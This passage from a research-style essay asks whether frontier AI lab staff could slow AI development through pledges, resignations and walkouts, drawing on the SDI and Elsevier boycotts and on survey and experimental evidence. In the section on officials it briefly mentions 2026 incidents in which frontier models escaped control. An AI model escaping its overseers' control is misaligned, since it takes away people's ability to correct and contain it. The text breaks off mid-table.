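Jacob Coxon, one of 533 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* from Anthropic, resigned six weeks after signing. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote on social media that neither company was acting responsibly. He left when Anthropic was reportedly weeks away from a stock market listing that could have valued it at nearly $2 trillion.

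Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the company's more senior employees were more worried. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind made similar statements. "Jacob took the group chat public," an Anthropic employee wrote to co-workers, according to The Irish Times. If the view was already common in private chats, Coxon's resignation mostly revealed existing agreement, much as a pledge tally is supposed to do.

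Executives responded within the week. Altman told his staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rivals. That Saturday, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, who rarely agree, called for investigations and regulation. Representative Ro Khanna called the staff's statements "a wake-up call" and wanted a new agency to regulate AI.

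A single resignation, backed by named colleagues, thus seems to have drawn more response from executives and Congress in a week than 1,300 signatures had in six weeks. This was probably partly because Coxon gave up his job, while the signers gave up nothing. But his language was also much stronger than the letter's, and he wrote after a summer of incidents that had frightened people inside and outside the labs. Views among lab leaders had also shifted before he resigned. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had said in a blog post on the Sunday before the resignation that he favoured voluntary steps to slow down. Amodei's essay was 3,800 words long, so he may have started it before Coxon left.

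The letter could even have made the resignation more effective, though one case isn't enough to test this. Reporters already knew that more than a thousand of Coxon's peers had asked for a way to slow down, so they had less reason to dismiss him as an eccentric.

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which began as an informal side project, went public two days after Coxon posted, based on the date in The Irish Times. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it and urged those who stayed in their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". Neither The Irish Times nor Astral Codex Ten gives a membership figure or mentions a specific demand with a deadline, so for now the coalition is better described as a support network than as a threat.

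Staff may already have much of the leverage that a formal threat would give them. Curi reports that top researchers are scarce enough for some to have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor said that chief executives must prioritise safety to keep them. Brockman cancelled a $25 million donation to a political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an auditing bill in California. Employees claim some credit for the company's change of approach, while OpenAI attributes its positions to the rapid progress of its technology. According to Curi, executives were also adapting to a political backlash and had come to see some regulation as inevitable.

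If the employees are right, executives gave ground because they feared that individuals would leave, though no one had counted how many. An explicit threshold could weaken this pressure. An executive who doesn't know how many people might quit may be more cautious than one who can see that 27 have pledged and that the pledge takes effect only at 100.

### From October to December

On 1 October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, alleging that they had mishandled sensitive information. The company denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns, but the three said the stated reasons were a pretext. They then published an open letter asking OpenAI to allow open discussion and outside safety auditing.

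OpenAI said it strongly supported those requests. It later reported a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic gave METR staff access similar to an employee's but advised against sharing model designs with them. The three deserve little credit for either arrangement, because the companies had promised outside evaluators this kind of access in September, before the firings.

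A larger protest did use the word "walkout", but lab staff didn't organise it. Irreplaceable called on the American public to join its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* on 20 October. Its partners included National Nurses United, the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement. The walkout's website quoted Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction, so a lab employee's public statement helped outsiders recruit for a demand that went well beyond anything most of his colleagues had signed.

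*Google Employees Petition to Let Schools Use Search Without AI* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that in November more than 500 Google workers signed a petition called "Let Students Search". Google had said that students would lose access to its search engine if their schools banned AI, and the petition asked the company to offer search without AI features. Like the April letter to Pichai, the petition made a request and had a public signature count.

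Frontier lab staff do not seem to have held a strike or mass walkout by early December 2026. The table compares the main cases. Percentages for the 2026 letters are rough because LinkedIn headcounts are imprecise and some letters were open to former staff.

| Case | Demand and any condition | Count and share | Names public? | What followed | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST boycott, April 2018 | No collaboration until the president rules out autonomous weapons | Over 50 outside researchers | Yes | Assurance almost at once; boycott ended within about a week | KAIST may never have planned such weapons |
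| Google staff against Project Maven, 2018 | End the contract; no formal condition | Thousands | Not established | Google did not renew; Palantir took over | Other forms of protest alongside the letter |
| OpenAI staff, November 2023 | Staff may leave for Microsoft unless the board resigns and reinstates Altman and Brockman | Over 700 of about 770 (more than 90%) | Yes, for senior staff at least | Altman back within days; one director stayed | Investors, Microsoft, Sutskever's reversal |
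| *We Will Not Be Divided*, February 2026 | Refuse surveillance and autonomous weapons work; no threat | About 1,100 (at most 0.5% of Google, about 1% of OpenAI) | Signer's choice | OpenAI signed with stated restrictions; Google later signed for "any lawful use" | Anthropic's stand had already raised the same issues |
| Google staff letter, April 2026 | Reject all classified work; no threat | Over 600 (about 0.3%) | Not established | Google signed a classified deal | Competitors accepted similar terms; refusing had become costly |
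| Google DeepMind UK union vote, May 2026 | Union representation; no strike threat found | Majority in favour | Not applicable | No strike by late October | The Pentagon deal came before the vote |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for tools to pace AI; no threat | 1,134 on the first day, later 1,386 (about 5% of three large labs' staff) | Signer's choice; 76% named on the first day | Wide coverage; OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | Hugging Face breach; companies already held similar views |
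| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Called on researchers to demand different conditions | One, with named colleagues in support | Yes | Executives backed slowing down; calls for regulation in Congress | A summer of incidents; executives were already moving |

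## Whether scientists and other pledgers kept their word

OpenAI's staff never had to carry out their 2023 threat to leave, because Altman came back. Pledges in other fields are better evidence of whether people keep such promises and of what happens when organisers publish a count for years. Most of those pledges took effect as soon as someone signed, so they provide more evidence about signers and public counts than about thresholds.

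### The boycott of Star Wars research

In March 1983, President Reagan called on scientists to build a shield that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". This led to a research programme called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), better known as Star Wars. It soon had an office that used grants to attract universities, as Nadis (1988) recounts in *After the Boycott*, and in 1985 the office boasted that the response from academics and others had been "immediate and overwhelming". Some physicists worried that officials would count every grant application as support for the programme. David Mermin of Cornell complained to the magazine Physics Today that each one would convey an "implicit scientific endorsement" to Congress.

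That summer, John Kogut and Michael Weissman at the University of Illinois and Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright at Cornell began circulating a pledge. Signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", according to the text reproduced in Thomsen's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (2018). The pledge was unconditional, and its stated aim was to persuade the public and Congress not to support the programme.

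The organisers counted signers as a share of each department, which is much easier to interpret than a bare total. By October 1985 the pledge had spread to more than 40 campuses, and most of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). At Harvard, a third had signed. NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* reported that 42 of Princeton's 56 physicists and 25 of its 42 mathematicians had signed. The organisers of a British version reported that 545 of the 1,051 scientists in the departments they had reached had signed by November 1986, according to Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research*.

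In May 1986, the American organisers announced at a press conference in Washington that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed. Majorities had signed in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*, though the organisers chose which departments to count. Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* reported that 57% of the faculty at the top 20 US physics departments had signed.

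| Date | US signers | Shares the organisers reported |
|---|---|---|
| October 1985 | No total given | Majority of physicists at 12 campuses |
| May 1986 | 6,500 | 57% at the top 20 physics departments; majorities in 59 physics departments |
| January 1988 | Over 7,000 | 57% at the top 20; half or more in 112 departments, including engineering |

About nine-tenths of the signers joined within the first year, much as most signers of *Pacing the Frontier* joined on its first day. Weissman told Nadis that people "get burned out" and that it is hard to find others to take over. Vera Kistiakowsky, who had circulated the pledge in MIT's physics department, saw little value in continuing. Few new people were signing, and she didn't want to harass those who had already declined.

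Jack Ruina thought the pressure on colleagues was a problem in itself. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he shared the worries about the programme's goals but urged "extreme caution". When 42 of the 56 people in a department have signed, the other 14 are easy to identify, and some of the 42 may have signed to avoid being among them. A secret pledge would largely remove this pressure. That would make a majority harder to reach but might make each signature more sincere.

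### Who signed, and who couldn't afford to

A physics professor could refuse SDI money and still keep her job, her salary and usually her other grants. *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger, 2011) quotes a peace group's press release, according to which many of the signers ordinarily accepted other military funding. Most were also giving up money they had never received. If a $100,000 grant had a one-in-ten chance of approval, promising not to apply cost a professor $10,000 on average, less the value of the time she saved by not applying.

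Signing carried some risk. According to Physics Today, Donald Hicks, an undersecretary of defense, told senators in 1985 that he was not particularly interested in giving the department's money to people who were "outspoken" in rejecting its aims. A professor who signed might therefore have lost other defense grants.

Scientists at government and industrial laboratories typically had little control over where their funding came from, and for some the pledge would have been "tantamount to promising to resign". Their organisers therefore wrote a separate letter, which asked Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research but did not commit signatories to refusing the work. More than 2,100 people from over 130 laboratories signed it, according to Nadis.

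Staff at frontier labs have more in common with these laboratory scientists, who signed a letter, than with the professors, whose boycott is often the first precedent people think of for a walkout by AI researchers. Nobody offered the laboratory scientists a conditional pledge, so this doesn't prove that they would have refused one. It does suggest that 57% of a profession will sign a promise only if it leaves their careers mostly intact.

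Physicists might have had many reasons not to sign the pledge, so the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, hired a polling firm to interview 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society by telephone. Of those interviewed, 54% thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction, 29% disagreed, and 62% opposed deploying it. The pledge had therefore given a fair impression of how physicists felt about the programme as a whole.

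But 77% of the physicists in the poll favoured basic laboratory research on SDI, which was close to what the signers had promised not to do. The poll covered physicists everywhere, not just those in the top 20 departments, so the two figures don't strictly conflict. Still, an official who took the pledge as evidence that physicists wanted the research to end would have been badly wrong. Officials could misread a pledge to halt capability work in the same way if many people signed it to express alarm rather than because they favoured a halt.

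Another survey shows how easily organisers can get a more favourable result. William Shurcliff, a retired Harvard physicist, wrote to all 1,505 US residents in the National Academy of Sciences' directory and told them in his first sentence that he thought SDI was "doomed to failure". Only 36% replied, and they opposed the programme by 461 to 20. The academy's members may have been more hostile to SDI than other physicists, but the size of the margin was probably due in large part to who chose to reply.

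Nobody seems to have checked systematically whether the signers kept their word, though someone could have compared the list of signers with the names on SDI grants. Nadis profiles several scientists who gave something up. David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned from an SDI advisory panel that paid $1,000 a day. Harrison Barrett, a physicist at the University of Arizona, left optical computing after 20 years because the field had become so tied to the military, and concentrated on medical imaging. Nadis chose these people because they had refused military work or money, so their stories can't show how many others quietly applied for a grant.

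### What the boycott changed

The boycott didn't leave SDI short of researchers. A spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the division that worked with universities received 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund only 10% of them. Even if half the proposals had been withdrawn, there would have been five for every grant. Gronlund conceded that "there are lots of people still willing to work on it". Bridger finds that thousands of scientists and engineers took the contracts that others had turned down.

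SDI officials also argued that the wrong people had signed. James Ionson, who ran the office that funded universities, said most signers worked in irrelevant fields. His colleague Simon Worden pointed out that very little of the programme was basic research. Both had an interest in saying so, but a boycott by theoretical physicists won't stop an engineering project. Ionson had been ordered to recruit "the most brilliant minds" in the country. According to Nadis, when many of them refused, he started saying that two second-rate scientists were as good as one first-rate one.

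A halt at the frontier labs could fail in the same way. Requiring N signers from every lab would prevent the labs from carrying on with each other's work, but it wouldn't stop them from hiring people who had never signed. How much this matters depends on how quickly a newcomer could replace someone who walked out. The K months of the May proposal may be too short for most replacements to become useful.

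The boycott had more success in politics. In the autumn of 1985, Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, the director of SDI, dismissed its opponents as a few sincere "diehards". A year later he told an interviewer that they were signing people up, that this was "having a lot of impact", and that he would very much have liked many of those people on his side. By October 1987, his office was playing the boycott down, and a spokesman insisted that there had been "absolutely no impact". Abrahamson's admission is better evidence than Kogut's claim, in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, that the campaign had convinced many members of Congress, because Abrahamson had good reason to minimize the boycott's effect.

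Congress did turn against the programme's budget and tried to cut over a third of Reagan's request for 1988, $2 billion out of $5.7 billion. Some congressional aides told Nadis that the boycott had been the biggest thing so far in the debate, but another said he couldn't tell how much of the change was due to it.

There were several other causes. A report by two senators in March 1987, based on interviews with more than 60 SDI researchers, found that a near-term system would stop at most 16% of Soviet warheads. The next month, the American Physical Society concluded that finding out whether lasers and similar weapons could work would take at least a decade of research. These findings gave Congress technical reasons to doubt the programme, which a list of names could not do. The pledge probably contributed mainly by making it implausible for officials to claim that scientists supported SDI.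 One Senate aide attributed the effect to "the sum total of scientific statements", from people who refused the work and from people who did it but were worried.

Universities also objected to how their research was portrayed. According to Bridger, MIT's president denounced attempts to present the university's research projects as an endorsement of SDI. Caltech's president complained that the Pentagon had made his university sound like a major site of SDI research, when it had one electrical engineer with a six-month contract.

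Wright recalled that for weeks, people in Cornell's computer room talked about little except the boycott, and some graduate students there later formed a group to consider whether it was possible to do science without working for the military. *Discursive Choices*, a study of the boycott as a social movement, argues that the scientists challenged how universities and the military did research together while presenting themselves in ways that fitted existing institutions. That may partly explain why so many were comfortable signing.

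Nadis suggests a closer parallel from 1957, when 18 leading West German scientists publicly refused to take part in any work on atomic bombs. He credits them with ending their government's bomb project. That is probably too much credit, because West Germany had already promised its allies in 1954 that it wouldn't make nuclear weapons on its own soil. But the episode shows that a refusal by a few people with rare skills can get as much attention as one by thousands.

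### The Elsevier boycott

The best evidence on whether signers keep their word comes from a boycott of Elsevier, a large scientific publisher. In 2012, academics who objected to its business practices started a website where researchers could publicly promise not to publish in its journals, review papers for them or do editorial work. Opening Science's *The Cost of Knowledge* reproduces the invitation, which asked people to withhold their support "unless they radically change how they operate". At that point, 5,600 people had signed. As with the KAIST boycott, the promise applied at once and would end if the target met the signers' demands.

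Four years later, Heyman, Moors and Storms (2016), in *On the Cost of Knowledge*, checked what signers had done. The work was slow, so they limited it to chemistry and psychology, with about 500 signers in each. They searched Google Scholar, ResearchGate, Elsevier's database and personal websites for what each person had published since promising not to publish with Elsevier. Nearly 40% had broken the promise.

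Forty percent is a high share of signers to break their promise, considering that their names were on a public website and anyone could look up their papers. The rate among signers who were tempted to break it must be higher. If a quarter of the signers would never have published with Elsevier anyway, the 40% who broke their promise would be 53% of the rest.

Signers who broke the Elsevier boycott had some excuses. A paper usually has several authors, and a professor may not want to deny a student the best journal in her field because of a promise the student never made. The boycott also had no end date, and Elsevier was still in business. The first three months are more relevant to a short halt, and if signers had lapsed at a steady rate over four years, only about 3% would have done so in that time. But an engineer who walks out loses her pay every month, while a chemist who avoids Elsevier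 has plenty of other journals to choose from.

The study can't show whether people kept their promise to stop reviewing, because journals normally keep reviewers' names secret. That secrecy made the promise easier to break unnoticed, but the promise was also easier to keep, since declining to review a paper saves a day's work. The study also can't show how much of the restraint was due to the pledge, because it didn't compare signers with similar researchers who hadn't signed.

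A pledge to stop capability work resembles the promise about reviewing more than the one about publishing. Colleagues can see whether someone has come into the office, but the May proposal also allows engineers to stay in their jobs and move to safety research, and outsiders can't easily tell whether an engineer who says she has moved really has. Organisers who want to know whether people kept their word would need to decide in advance what counts as breaking it and who will check.

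### Pledges that wait for a number

PledgeBank, a website that the British civic group mySociety opened in 2005, let people make pledges that took effect once a set number of others signed. In one successful pledge, 1,000 people promised to give £5 a month to a new digital rights organisation, which became the Open Rights Group. Free Our Knowledge later applied the idea to academics, who can promise to change how they do or publish research once enough of their peers promise the same.

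PledgeBank's best-known pledge was to refuse to register for a British identity card, and to give £10 to a legal defence fund, if 10,000 other people would do the same. More than 10,000 people signed, which triggered the pledge, but the government abolished the cards in 2010 before making everyone register, so most signers never had to refuse. A pledge can therefore be counted as a success for reaching its number without anyone learning whether the signers would have gone through with it.

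Most attempts to gather a fixed number of names fail long before they reach it. In *Petition Growth and Success Rates on the UK No. 10 Downing Street*, Hale, Margetts and Yasseri found that only about 6% of more than 8,000 petitions to the British government reached the 500 signatures needed for an official reply. The number of signatures on the first day helped predict the final total. When the government moved to a new site with a threshold of 10,000 signatures, the same researchers found that over 99% of 20,000 petitions fell short, and that a petition's success or failure was practically settled within 24 hours.

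Comparing a pledge with petitions probably understates its chances, because anyone can start a petition in a few minutes and most people never hear about it, while a pledge aimed at a few thousand lab employees could reach nearly all of them. The first day still matters, because a pledge that starts with only three signatures may never attract many more. That is a good reason to find many of the signers before the site opens, as the organisers of *Pacing the Frontier* did.

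A current example of a numeric trigger is the march in Washington, which will go ahead only if it receives 100,000 pledges. It is linked to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *March to Stop Superintelligence* explains that large marches can be very powerful but small ones "can send the wrong message". If the pledges fall short, the organisers will turn to other strategies. *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March* says they aim to give at least a month's notice before the march.

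The organisers say that reaching 100,000 pledges might take months or years, and they have set no deadline. The pledge therefore can't fail on a particular day, but the earliest pledges will be the least reliable by the time they matter. Someone who signed as a student might have a job and children when the email arrives. If people dropped out at the rate found in the Elsevier study, 100,000 pledges would produce 60,000 marchers, and the organisers would need about 167,000 pledges to get the 100,000 marchers they had promised. They could ask everyone to confirm before fixing a date, which would take little effort and give a much better estimate of turnout.

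The count also depends on accurate data. One early signer commented that they had entered their name and email address twice and weren't sure whether the site had counted them as two people. A few duplicates would hardly matter among 100,000 marchers, but they could if the threshold were 100. Another reader pledged despite disagreeing with the book's thesis, and thought that wording the pledge around that thesis would put off many others who opposed building superintelligence.

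### Mirror life

The case of mirror life, which partly inspired the May proposal, had no threshold and no tally. Many molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or right hand. Mirror life would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems might not recognise mirror bacteria, and the viruses that limit ordinary bacteria couldn't infect them, so an escaped strain might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

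In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about mirror bacteria in the journal *Science*. They recommended that nobody create the bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts. Some of the scientists had been working towards creating them, including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, who had been trying to build a mirror cell and stopped.

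Adamala and the others gave up a long-term ambition they had worked toward for years, along with some prospect of funding and fame, but they didn't have to leave their jobs or their field. She could go on building ordinary synthetic cells, and the group saw no reason to stop research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. No company was selling mirror bacteria or had promised investors that it soon would.

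The field was also small enough for a few dozen people to include many of its leading figures. They could examine the evidence together and announce a shared conclusion, so they didn't need a website to count how many others would join. Staff at seven competing AI companies can't do this as easily. Some have far more money at stake, and many disagree about whether their work is dangerous at all. AI models are useful now, so a halt would take something away from people who rely on them.

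The mirror life scientists have had little chance to break their word, either. When they published their warning, they thought that making a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. Their word will be harder to keep if researchers overcome the remaining technical obstacles and someone who never signed the article is about to make a mirror bacterium.

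## Surveys and experiments on how researchers, officials and the public respond

The May 2026 proposal depends on how many people at the labs are worried enough to stop work, and on whether officials and the public would take a count of pledges more seriously than another list of opinions. Social scientists can measure both. Several surveys have measured researchers' worries, but there is hardly any research on what they would do about them. The experiments on officials and the public mostly tested responses to street protests, climate researchers and warnings from chief executives, so applying the results to a pledge takes some guesswork.

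### What AI researchers believe

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* takes its figures from an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The sample was 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Besides the 73% who were worried about bioweapons and authoritarian control, 79% expressed substantial or extreme concern about the manipulation of public opinion, and 86% about disinformation such as deepfakes. When asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, 1,321 people gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very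 large numbers.

AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, so only about 14% took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them assumed an existential-risk perspective. The concerned share of all those invited would be about 10% if everyone who didn't take part was unconcerned, and about 96% if they were all concerned. The true share is presumably much closer to the 73% found among respondents than to either extreme, but the survey alone can't show how close.

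The survey's sample is a bigger problem for the proposal, because it covered published AI researchers in general, many of whom don't work at frontier labs. Despite their concern, respondents also disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, and about 68% thought good outcomes from AI that outperforms humans were more likely than bad ones.

Newer surveys are smaller or ask about something else. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% agreed that technical researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks". Many respondents were unfamiliar with specific ideas in AI safety. Someone could also agree with that statement while thinking a catastrophe very unlikely.

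Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* gives nearly the opposite impression. It classified the concerns researchers described, found that they often worried about misuse, and concluded that most weren't worried about extinction. The two results may be compatible. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 5% when asked for a number might still write about deepfakes when asked what worries her. If so, surveys that ask directly about extinction will overstate how much researchers think about it, and perhaps how much they would give up because of it.

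Researchers seem less supportive of restrictions on AI than the public. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked both groups about AI systems that have experiences of their own. Two-thirds of researchers disagreed with a government ban on such systems, compared with 41% of the public. Researchers were almost evenly split on immediate regulation, with 41% in favour and 40% against, while 66% of the public supported it. These questions concern an unusual kind of AI, so the answers are only weak evidence of attitudes to a general slowdown.

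In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about the speed of AI progress and its effect on the United States over 20 years (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Such forecasts help explain why researchers might be worried, but they don't commit anyone to anything.

### What researchers would do

Two quick searches found no published survey on whether AI researchers would stop work, and under what conditions. One may exist, but for now the proposal's most important number, how many researchers would stop under given conditions, is unknown.

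The closest thing to a survey on such pledges is one by AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers their awareness of concerns, how companies evaluate those concerns, and what stops people from speaking up. AIWI plans to publish a report but has not yet posted results on its website. Speaking up is also very different from walking out, since an engineer who is willing to email a regulator may not be willing to give up three months' pay.

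The AIWI survey shows how organisers could get past some of the obstacles that held up the May proposal. Coventry University's ethics board has approved the survey, and respondents don't have to name themselves or their employer. To keep out impostors, AIWI recruits through channels it can verify and asks small factual questions that only an insider could answer.

The survey site promises "no metadata collection" in one place but says in another that AIWI monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. The engineers most worried about exposure are the most likely to notice the contradiction. It will also be hard to estimate shares of each lab's staff from the results, because anyone with the link can take part and people who have had trouble raising concerns have more reason to do so.

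A survey for a pledge would have to be more specific. Organisers could ask engineers whether they would stop capability work for three months if 50 people at every lab did the same, then ask again with 200 and 1,000. From the answers, organisers could estimate the personal thresholds in Granovetter's model, which they need to choose N sensibly. Nearly 40% of the Elsevier signers whose publications researchers checked had broken their promise, so organisers should treat the answers as an upper limit on how many engineers would actually stop.

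### Belgian politicians and two kinds of protest

The most relevant experiment on officials is in *Demonstrating Power* (Wouters and Walgrave, 2017). In spring 2015, Wouters and Walgrave visited 269 Belgian politicians, including 12 ministers and 251 members of national and regional parliaments. This was 65% of those they had contacted, a high response rate. Each politician watched two short television news reports about a demonstration for a clearer and more humane asylum policy. The politicians knew the reports were fictional.

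Wouters and Walgrave varied several features of the demonstration at random. Turnout was either about 500 ("much less" than expected) or over 5,000 (more than expected). The marchers either had a single message or also demanded peace in Syria. They either stayed calm or broke shop windows. To show commitment, some versions said this was the second demonstration in a row and that another would follow next week. After each report, the politicians gave ratings from 0 to 10 on how much the issue mattered to them, how far they agreed with the demonstrators, and whether they would consider acting.

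The table gives the rise in each rating, in points, when a feature was high rather than low. An asterisk marks results that could easily be due to chance.

| Feature | Importance of the issue | Agreement | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger turnout | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Single message | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Peaceful behaviour | 0.03* | 0.38 | 0.12* |
| Further action planned | 0.18* | 0.11* | 0.16* |

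So officials respond to numbers, but only a little. A tenfold increase in demonstrators raised politicians' intention to act by less than half a point. Their own background and views mattered far more. The model predicts an intention to act of 9.5 for a French-speaking, left-wing asylum specialist with the most favourable views, and 2.2 for a politician with the opposite profile. That gap is about 17 times the effect of the tenfold increase in turnout. Most of these politicians had already made up their minds about asylum, though, and Wouters and Walgrave expect protests to have more influence on newer issues, which may include AI.

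The politicians also learned whether turnout had beaten expectations, so some of the effect may have come from surprise. This matters for a pledge because nobody knows what a good count would be. A count of 125 names may look like a failure to reporters who expected 500, but it could impress them if they had expected 30.

Commitment had the weakest effects in the experiment, although a pledge is supposed to persuade because its signers are committed. This isn't strong evidence against the proposal, because planning another march next week is a very mild commitment compared with risking a job. Still, the experiment supports the proposal's reliance on numbers but offers little support for its reliance on sacrifice.

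A later Belgian study casts some doubt even on the effect of a protest's size. Leuschner (2024), in *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians' Engagement with Protests*, gave 1,003 local politicians a written scenario about a housing protest by either 10 or 500 people. The larger protest didn't make them significantly more willing to listen to the protesters or meet them, but it made them more likely to raise the issue within their party, less likely to ignore the protest, and more likely to want police there. Peaceful protesters got a better response than a group that included squatters, although left-wing politicians were about as willing to listen to either. A specific demand to convert a vacant office into affordable housing did no better than a vague one to resolve the housing crisis.

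Leuschner used local politicians, a different issue and text instead of video, and asked about different reactions, so this was not an exact replication. Both studies found that a large turnout can get a subject onto the agenda, but their results differ on whether it makes politicians more sympathetic in other ways.

Both studies also assume that politicians care about protests because protesters vote. On average, the politicians in Leuschner's experiment guessed that 29% of the protesters were their own voters, and a large turnout raised the guess by only 2.4 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. AI researchers have very few votes outside the places where the labs are based. An official would care about 125 of them because of what they know, and neither experiment tested the effect of expertise. Their knowledge could make a count of researchers more persuasive than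 a march of the same size, or an official who hears from no voters could still do nothing.

Officials may not need much persuading about the danger either. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey of national security leaders, found that 61% thought the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI had reached or passed what they would accept to keep America ahead. The survey closed before that year's incidents in which frontier models escaped control. If these views are typical of policymakers, telling them that researchers are worried will add little. They would be more likely to change course if they thought slowing down was politically safe, or that China would do it too.

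### Whether people infer safety from researchers staying in their jobs

The proposal's claim about public reassurance resembles one about climate researchers that Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber tested in 2016. In two randomised online surveys, people read about a researcher who gave advice on saving energy and had either a large or a small carbon footprint. A large footprint greatly reduced the researcher's credibility, which made people less inclined to follow the advice. In a follow-up study, the damage was much smaller if the researcher had since cut their emissions.

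This supports the general claim that people judge experts by what they do. But the proposal depends on a more specific claim, that people take researchers' continued work on AI as a sign that it is safe. Someone can ignore a frequent flyer's advice to stop flying and still believe that the climate is warming. Similarly, a voter might think an AI researcher is a hypocrite without concluding that AI is safe. The researcher may also have a better excuse than the frequent flyer, because she can say that she stays to make the models less dangerous, or that someone more reckless would replace her, and some people will believe her.

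The studies are also less encouraging for a pledge than for a walkout. Until the trigger is met, a signatory still goes to work and trains more capable models. To a sceptic, she may look like a climate researcher who promises to stop flying once enough colleagues do. The climate researchers in the follow-up regained credibility after changing their behaviour, which the signatory has not yet done.

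### Warnings from experts and statements of agreement

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted moment by moment to scripts about AI risk. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found the July script's warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the August script, Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of the Hugging Face breach, and the catastrophic risks then seemed plausible to both groups. Most participants hadn't heard of the breach, and many were horrified.

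This is discouraging for pledges and anything else that relies on the authority of insiders. But Engagious didn't randomly assign participants to the two scripts, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time. For example, it dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber and acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction. It also didn't report the number of participants in its summary. Chief executives also profit from AI, so conservatives who distrust them might be more receptive to an engineer who has something to lose.

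Participants supported all six policies that Engagious tested, including a "kill switch" and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners who want such rules may therefore not need to convince the public that researchers are frightened. The Centre for Future Generations reached a similar conclusion from a message test with 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The test measured how well each theme mobilises people, not whether they believe it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found that talk of extinction doesn't seem to crowd out other worries either.

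A long discussion might change people's views more than a short message. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard in March 2026, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70% among the 89 people who answered both before and after it. But these people had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and their starting median was ten times that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. There was also no comparison group, and some people may have raised their answers because they could tell what the organisers hoped for.

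Telling people that scientists agree can also change their views. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which such messages increased support for AI that benefits society. The researchers assigned the messages at random, so the increase can be attributed to the messages. However, the messages were favourable to AI, and a warning might not reduce support as much.

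A pledge tally also differs from a claim that nearly all scientists agree, because that claim depends on a high percentage and a pledge would probably attract a low one. If the 125 pledgers in the proposal's example worked at Anthropic, a spokesman could truthfully reply that almost 98% of the staff hadn't signed. Anyone who took that figure as the staff's judgment of the danger would end up less worried than before.

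### Polls around the 2026 letters

Most American voters wanted AI development to slow down long before lab staff asked for it. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The two polls below came about two months after *Pacing the Frontier* launched on 28 July 2026.

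| Poll | Dates and sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
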